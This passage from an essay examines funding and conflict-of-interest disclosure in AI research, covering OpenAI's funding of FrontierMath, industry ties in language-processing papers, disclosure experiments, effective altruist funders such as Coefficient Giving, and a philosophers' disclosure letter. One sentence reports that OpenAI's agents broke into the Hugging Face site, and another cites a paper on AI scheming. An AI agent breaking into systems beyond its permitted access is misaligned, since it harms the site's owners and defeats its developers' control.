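The Pymetrics auditors told their readers who paid, but funding is not always disclosed from the start. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's funding came to light only that December, when the company announced its model o3's record score on the test.

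Readers had missed more than the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions and owns them. The company has access to the questions and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch held back. A company that has the answers to a test could train a model on them, or use them to decide which version of a model to release. Access doesn't show that OpenAI did either, and Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that the company wouldn't train on the material. But readers who thought the record was set on questions OpenAI had no access to were mistaken.

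The mathematicians who contributed questions also had an interest in knowing about the funding. A contractor on the project wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, that most contributors believed the questions would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. The contractor also believed that some of the paper's named authors did not know OpenAI was paying. People who worry about AI capabilities might have declined the work if they had known, and disclosure after publication comes too late to give them that choice.

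Epoch AI has admitted that it should have been more transparent. It now publishes the donor, date and amount of each donation of $70,000 or more, including a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. This is better than what most research groups do, but a list of donations might not include a commission like OpenAI's.

The NeurIPS rule would have required FrontierMath only to name OpenAI as a funder. FAccT's 2023 rule would also have required a description of OpenAI's part in accessing and collecting the data, from which readers might have learned who held the answers. Neither rule applies to a benchmark that a group posts online without submitting it to a conference, as AI groups often do.

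### How common are industry ties?

Bosten and Kleinberg found that 27.65% of 58,687 language processing papers published at Association for Computational Linguistics venues from 2000 to 2024 had at least one author with an industry affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. Only 2.68% of the papers came entirely from industry, so most of the ties are collaborations between companies and universities. Papers with an industry-affiliated author made up 18% of workshop papers and 35% of papers at EMNLP, one of the field's most prestigious conferences.

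They call each of these affiliations a conflict of interest by definition, whether or not it affected the work. This makes the papers easy to count but lumps together very different cases. A Google employee who studies Finnish word endings counts the same as one who compares Google's chatbot with a rival's. Readers can already see almost every counted tie on the byline, but a professor who relies on company grants and lists only a university counts as academic.

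Bosten and Kleinberg note that the ACL does not require a conflict of interest statement, although the same researchers must provide one when they publish in journals. They propose a short statement or a checkbox at submission. A checkbox would at least flag a professor who has company grants, but readers would struggle to learn much from a box that a third of authors tick.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues used the Scopus database to identify the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. From 2018 to 2022, about 10% of the papers acknowledged industry funding, and 51% acknowledged only public or non-profit funding. Despite the title, the industry category is wider than Big Tech because it includes any funder that is neither public nor non-profit.

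They treat their figure as a lower bound because it depends on what authors chose to report, and authors forget to acknowledge funders or leave out free computing time. The recorded share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, which could mean that companies funded fewer papers or that authors mentioned company funding less often. NeurIPS, which requires authors to list their funding, isn't in the sample because Scopus didn't cover it.

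In language processing, the recorded share of industry-funded papers was 11% over a period when more than a quarter of papers had an industry author. Much of the difference probably comes from employees, who have a salary and no grant to acknowledge. Either number alone would therefore understate or overstate industry influence. Influence also depends on which papers people read. In the same study, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. However, the correlation between funding type and citations was weak, and companies may fund researchers who were already well known.

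### Does disclosure change anyone's judgement?

People who argue for disclosure assume that readers can use it. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, published in the BMJ in 2019. Reviewers who received authors' full conflict of interest disclosures before reviewing a manuscript rated its quality 2.74 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.70 for reviewers who didn't receive them. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the disclosures had no clear effect even for manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict.

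The reviewers may have ignored the information, or they may have read the methods, found them sound and seen no reason to mark the paper down. The second response is defensible if sponsors mostly affect which studies appear. Either way, the trial suggests that FAccT and NeurIPS lose little by hiding funding from reviewers. It is weaker evidence about ordinary readers, who spend less time on the methods, and it did not test disclosures as detailed as FAccT's five aspects.

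An older experiment gives more cause for concern, because disclosure made people's estimates less accurate. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look at the jar sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. When the second group had to disclose this incentive, their suggestions averaged about $24, compared with about $20 without disclosure. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the increase.

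The researchers suggest two reasons. Advisers who expect others to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it, and once they have warned people, they may feel entitled to exaggerate. An author who has declared a company grant could likewise feel freer to write an enthusiastic abstract. But the effect could be much smaller in research because authors, unlike the advisers in the experiment, face reviewers and critics who can check their work. Nobody seems to have tested the effect on AI papers.

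If readers correct poorly for a conflict they know about, it helps to have safeguards that don't rely on their correction. The National Academies committee that Young and colleagues cite lists several for medicine, including independent review and selling shares in an affected company. The 50 FrontierMath questions that Epoch withheld from OpenAI are another. If a model does much worse on those than on the questions OpenAI can see, Epoch can detect the problem without knowing how OpenAI used its copy.

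## Should authors disclose effective altruist or longtermist ties?

A grant from an EA-linked funder is an ordinary financial tie, and the NeurIPS funding rules already cover it. The dispute is over what else, if anything, authors should disclose, such as working for an EA organisation, belonging to the movement in some other way, or believing in longtermism. Readers can often check a grant against the funder's records, but the EA movement has no roll of members, and readers have to take an author's word about beliefs.

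### Why critics want to know

The best-known argument that EA money steers AI research comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. Gebru (2022) argued in the Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that research priorities follow funding, and that much of it came from billionaires attached to one ideology. Gebru gave the example of a NeurIPS safety workshop that advertised $100,000 in best paper awards and sponsorship from the FTX Future Fund. That fund was the EA charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had just gone bankrupt.

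Gebru's argument is a good reason to want funders named, though she didn't call for disclosure statements. Naming them lets readers see when one funder is behind many papers, a pattern no single paper shows. The argument is weaker on how the money is used. Gebru blamed EA for a race to build larger models, and counted Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among the billionaires behind it, noting that both had spoken at EA conferences. But investing in a company that builds models is very different from paying a university to study their dangers, and a disclosure that said only "EA funding" wouldn't distinguish between them.

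Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticised research on existential risk for lacking a rigorous and safe method. Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately warned them they could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised central EA figures, and that some people tried to stop the paper. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. By Cremer's account, the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA.

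This is evidence that people feared losing money, and Cremer said they didn't know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, replied with regret and offered to fund or otherwise encourage in-depth criticism of EA and longtermism. The offer was decent, but a critic who accepted it would depend on the people they were criticizing. Disclosure wouldn't solve the problem either, because a researcher who drops a critical paper to protect a grant has no paper in which to disclose it. If Cremer is right about the reviewers, editors have at least as much reason to ask reviewers about their commitments as to ask authors.

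The small number of funders makes this fear easier to understand. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. The guide also cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of the field's philanthropic funding through 2024. Its writer opens by disclosing that Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and the writer's former employer. Disclosure matters more when funding is this concentrated, because an author who upsets Coefficient has few other funders to turn to. But if most papers in a field have the same funding line, it doesn't help readers choose between them.

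EA funders may also have a financial interest in AI. Most of Coefficient's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that a lot of the wealth of Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, depends on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, whose chief executive expects a wave of new philanthropy once AI companies sell shares to the public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth.

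Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects the idea that it is the "Anthropic Foundation". He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the EA label has "a lot of baggage" and that many Coefficient staff come from outside EA. But he also called EA's goal of using reason and evidence to help others "pretty core" to Coefficient, and said that Coefficient funds a lot of EA's infrastructure. So readers can infer something about the funder's outlook from a Coefficient grant, but very little about the grantee's.

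### What the label tells a reader

Critics of EA disagree about which way it biases people. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Three weeks earlier, in the Stanford Review article *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) accused EA-affiliated researchers, politicians and industry leaders of a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. A reader who believed both would have to correct the same author's paper for a bias toward AI companies and a bias toward slowing them down.

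Authors who hope to work with the US government now also have a practical reason not to disclose ties to effective altruism. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation use such attacks to discredit worry about AI risk in general. But they also cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, so most people who worry about this have probably never called themselves effective altruists.

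But a person's history with the movement sometimes matters. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) discusses a researcher who quit Anthropic and publicly warned that the labs were gambling with human survival. Goertzel first thought Coxon was a programmer alarmed by his own work, then concluded that he had belonged to an organised group with these fears before joining OpenAI or Anthropic. If that is right, the resignation is weaker evidence about what Coxon saw inside the company. It doesn't affect his arguments about AI, which readers can assess without knowing who made them. A paper is mostly argument and data, so an author's membership usually matters less there than in a personal warning.

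It is also unclear who counts as a member. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired that she doesn't identify with the effective altruist label, although her husband co-founded Open Philanthropy. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They could truthfully deny being members while keeping the same funders, colleagues and opinions. A rule requiring authors to disclose membership would therefore mainly identify those who still call themselves effective altruists.

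People with effective altruist or longtermist ties disagree with one another. Many of Anthropic's employees are associated with effective altruism, and so are some of the company's strongest opponents. Cremer and Kemp say they agree with parts of longtermism, so a one-word disclosure would group them with the people they criticised.

Disclosing membership might still be useful if shared beliefs distort a whole field. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, describes researchers and funders who live, work and date within the same small circles. Its writer discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. The article quotes a paper on AI "scheming" (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals), which warns that concerned researchers may over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour. But readers couldn't tell from a line about membership on every paper which experiment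 had been over-interpreted. A comparison with a model that had no reason to scheme would help them more.

### Would the same rule apply to everyone?

A rule that singled out effective altruism would treat the funders of its critics as neutral. FAccT's executive committee avoided this problem by asking every member to disclose all funding and interests. In these disclosures, the philosopher Seth Lazar lists research money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, alongside OpenAI, Google and others. Meg Young, who co-wrote the critique of corporate capture at FAccT, lists the funders of her employer, the Data and Society Research Institute. They include the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations, which have their own political aims.

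Most importantly, both entries let a critic see where the money came from. Lazar's list shows the risk of guessing someone's opinions from their funders, because it would support several incompatible guesses. The ties differ in closeness. Lazar received research funding, while the foundations on Young's list fund Young's employer, which Young says has a gift policy meant to protect its independence. Neither entry lists amounts or what the funders asked for. Lazar and Young weren't asked in the instructions for authors to describe their political or moral beliefs, and neither did.

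### The philosophers' letter

In July 2026 philosophers had a similar argument about their own journals. The philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender wrote an open letter asking journals to require authors to disclose any conflict of interest that would reasonably appear to relate to their research. The letter, quoted at length in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, covers jobs, consulting, grants and investments. It also covers non-financial ties such as former affiliations, free access to a company's models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies. By mid-July it had more than 200 signatures, according to Xu's (2026) Chinese news report, *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系*.

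This list would cover an EA-affiliated author's Coefficient grant and probably a past job at an EA organisation, but not a belief in longtermism. It might also miss a marriage to a grantmaker, because a foundation isn't obviously a "relevant company".

O'Connor and Callender, in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, base their case on what they call the tobacco strategy, in which a company skews a literature by funding more work on questions that suit it. For example, a social media company might fund studies of why users spread misinformation, which draws attention away from what its platform does. O'Connor and Callender also say that philosophy never developed proper disclosure norms for private funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Koch, Mellon and Templeton foundations.

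Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, accepts disclosure but thinks the letter addresses the smaller problem. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), Kumar argues that most work in AI ethics is already hostile to AI, partly because journals and grant committees reward philosophers for finding problems, so a few enthusiasts with industry money make the literature less lopsided. Kumar worries more about ideological funders. The Mellon Foundation decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grantmaking, and Kumar says that it has a virtual monopoly on humanities funding and that academics twist their projects to fit. Kumar thinks disclosure does little about this because colleagues who share Mellon's politics won't count its money against anyone. Kumar discloses a grant from the John Templeton Foundation at the end of the essay.

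Callender replied in the comments on the post that a biased minority can still do great damage. Public and non-profit money paid for most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, and a handful of scientists had a huge effect on climate change denial because politicians and journalists used their work. This is a good answer to the claim that a few funded philosophers are harmless, but it doesn't address Kumar's point about Mellon. Kumar replied that professional and social incentives distort philosophy more than industry does. Neither counted how often funded papers reach conclusions that suit the funder. They hardly need to settle this to decide on disclosure, because Kumar notes that the letter supports the same practice for all external funding, which would include Mellon's.

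Kumar's argument about Mellon applies fairly directly to Coefficient. Both foundations can say that they fund a topic and leave the conclusion to the researcher. But if a researcher funded to study catastrophic risk from AI concludes that the risk is negligible, that conclusion is also an argument for ending the grant programme.

### Should authors disclose beliefs?

In the same discussion, Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter, asked where disclosure would stop. Lin said that if the aim is to expose motivated reasoning, someone could make a similar case for disclosing religion, politics and even voting records. O'Connor answered that industry is different, because companies get involved in research to protect dangerous products and systematically push the research in one direction. Lin replied that churches and political parties do that too.

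O'Connor's distinction works better for individuals than for institutions. A longtermist author who reached a view by reasoning isn't under pressure from anyone, while a longtermist funder can reward hundreds of people for sharing that view. This is a reason to require authors to disclose the grant but not the belief. The distinction doesn't show that the belief is harmless, since a sincere believer may well misread evidence more badly than an indifferent consultant.

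Some science journals already go further. A clause in *Science*'s policy, as quoted by Lin, asks authors, reviewers and editors to disclose political, religious or other convictions about a paper's subject if these could bias its publication. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, the guidance shared by medical editors, treats financial ties as the most likely to undermine credibility, but says that intellectual beliefs may also be seen as conflicts.

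When leading medical journals began using a form to ask authors about political and religious associations, a writer at History News Network called it an assault on privacy and on science itself, arguing that what matters is whether an experiment can be independently reproduced. BioCentury made much the same objection to *Nature*'s policy on non-financial interests. This argument is persuasive for a chemistry experiment, but much less so for an estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2060, which nobody can reproduce and which rests on judgement at nearly every step.

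Someone at *The Journal of Philosophy* commented on the post that its editors would consider the letter before reopening submissions, but no philosophy journal appears to have announced a new policy since.

### An invented paper

Suppose two authors write a paper called *The Probability of an AI Catastrophe by 2060*. They ask 40 experts for three probabilities: that someone builds AI more capable than humans by 2060, that people then lose control of it, and that the loss of control leads to a catastrophe. The average answers are 80%, 30% and 50%. Multiplied together, they give 12%. The funding line might read:

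> Coefficient Giving paid for this work through a $180,000 grant to the first author's institute.

A reader learns that the funder considers AI risk important and that the first author may want another grant. Since so much of the field has the same funder, this is a weak reason to trust the paper less than its neighbours. The role-of-funder line says more:

> A Coefficient grantmaker suggested the topic and commented on our list of experts. Coefficient did not see the results before we published them and had no right to stop us.

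Now the reader knows where to look. If the grantmaker's comments led the authors to add experts who work on AI safety, the averages could be too high, and the reader can check the list. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticises a United Nations panel for stopping short of this: it named its funders, but "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". The audit of Pymetrics is a reminder that even a full account of the funder's role doesn't make the work independent. The statement of commitments might say:

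> Before we began, the first author put the probability of a catastrophe at 20% and the second author put it at 2%. The first author is a longtermist and wanted to count a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, and we did. When we asked the experts about mass deaths only, their last answer fell from 50% to 25% and our estimate fell from 12% to 6%.

This is the most useful of the three, but the word "longtermist" adds almost nothing. Someone can be a longtermist and think that AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Longtermism affected this estimate through the definition of a catastrophe, and the authors report that effect in numbers. They could delete the label with little loss to the reader, and a hostile official could no longer quote it.

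EA writers, and the overlapping online community of rationalists, have a habit that does part of this job without any labels. They often begin an essay with an "epistemic status" note, which says how confident they are and how much work lies behind the piece. For the invented paper, it could be:

> Epistemic status: We are fairly confident in the 30%, because the experts mostly agreed, but not at all confident in the 50%, where answers ran from 1% to 95%. Nobody outside the team has checked our code.

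"Reasoning transparency" is a fuller version, in which writers show throughout a document which considerations support its conclusion and how strong the evidence is for each. 80,000 Hours recommends it to grantmakers so that colleagues can "push back for the right reasons".

A note like this takes the author very little effort and doesn't reveal anyone's ties. It also points the reader to the 50%, the least well-supported number in the paper, which a list of affiliations would not do. But authors still have to judge their own confidence, and someone who began at 20% may feel sure of a step that an outsider would find weak. The note also doesn't mention the grantmaker who commented on the list of experts.
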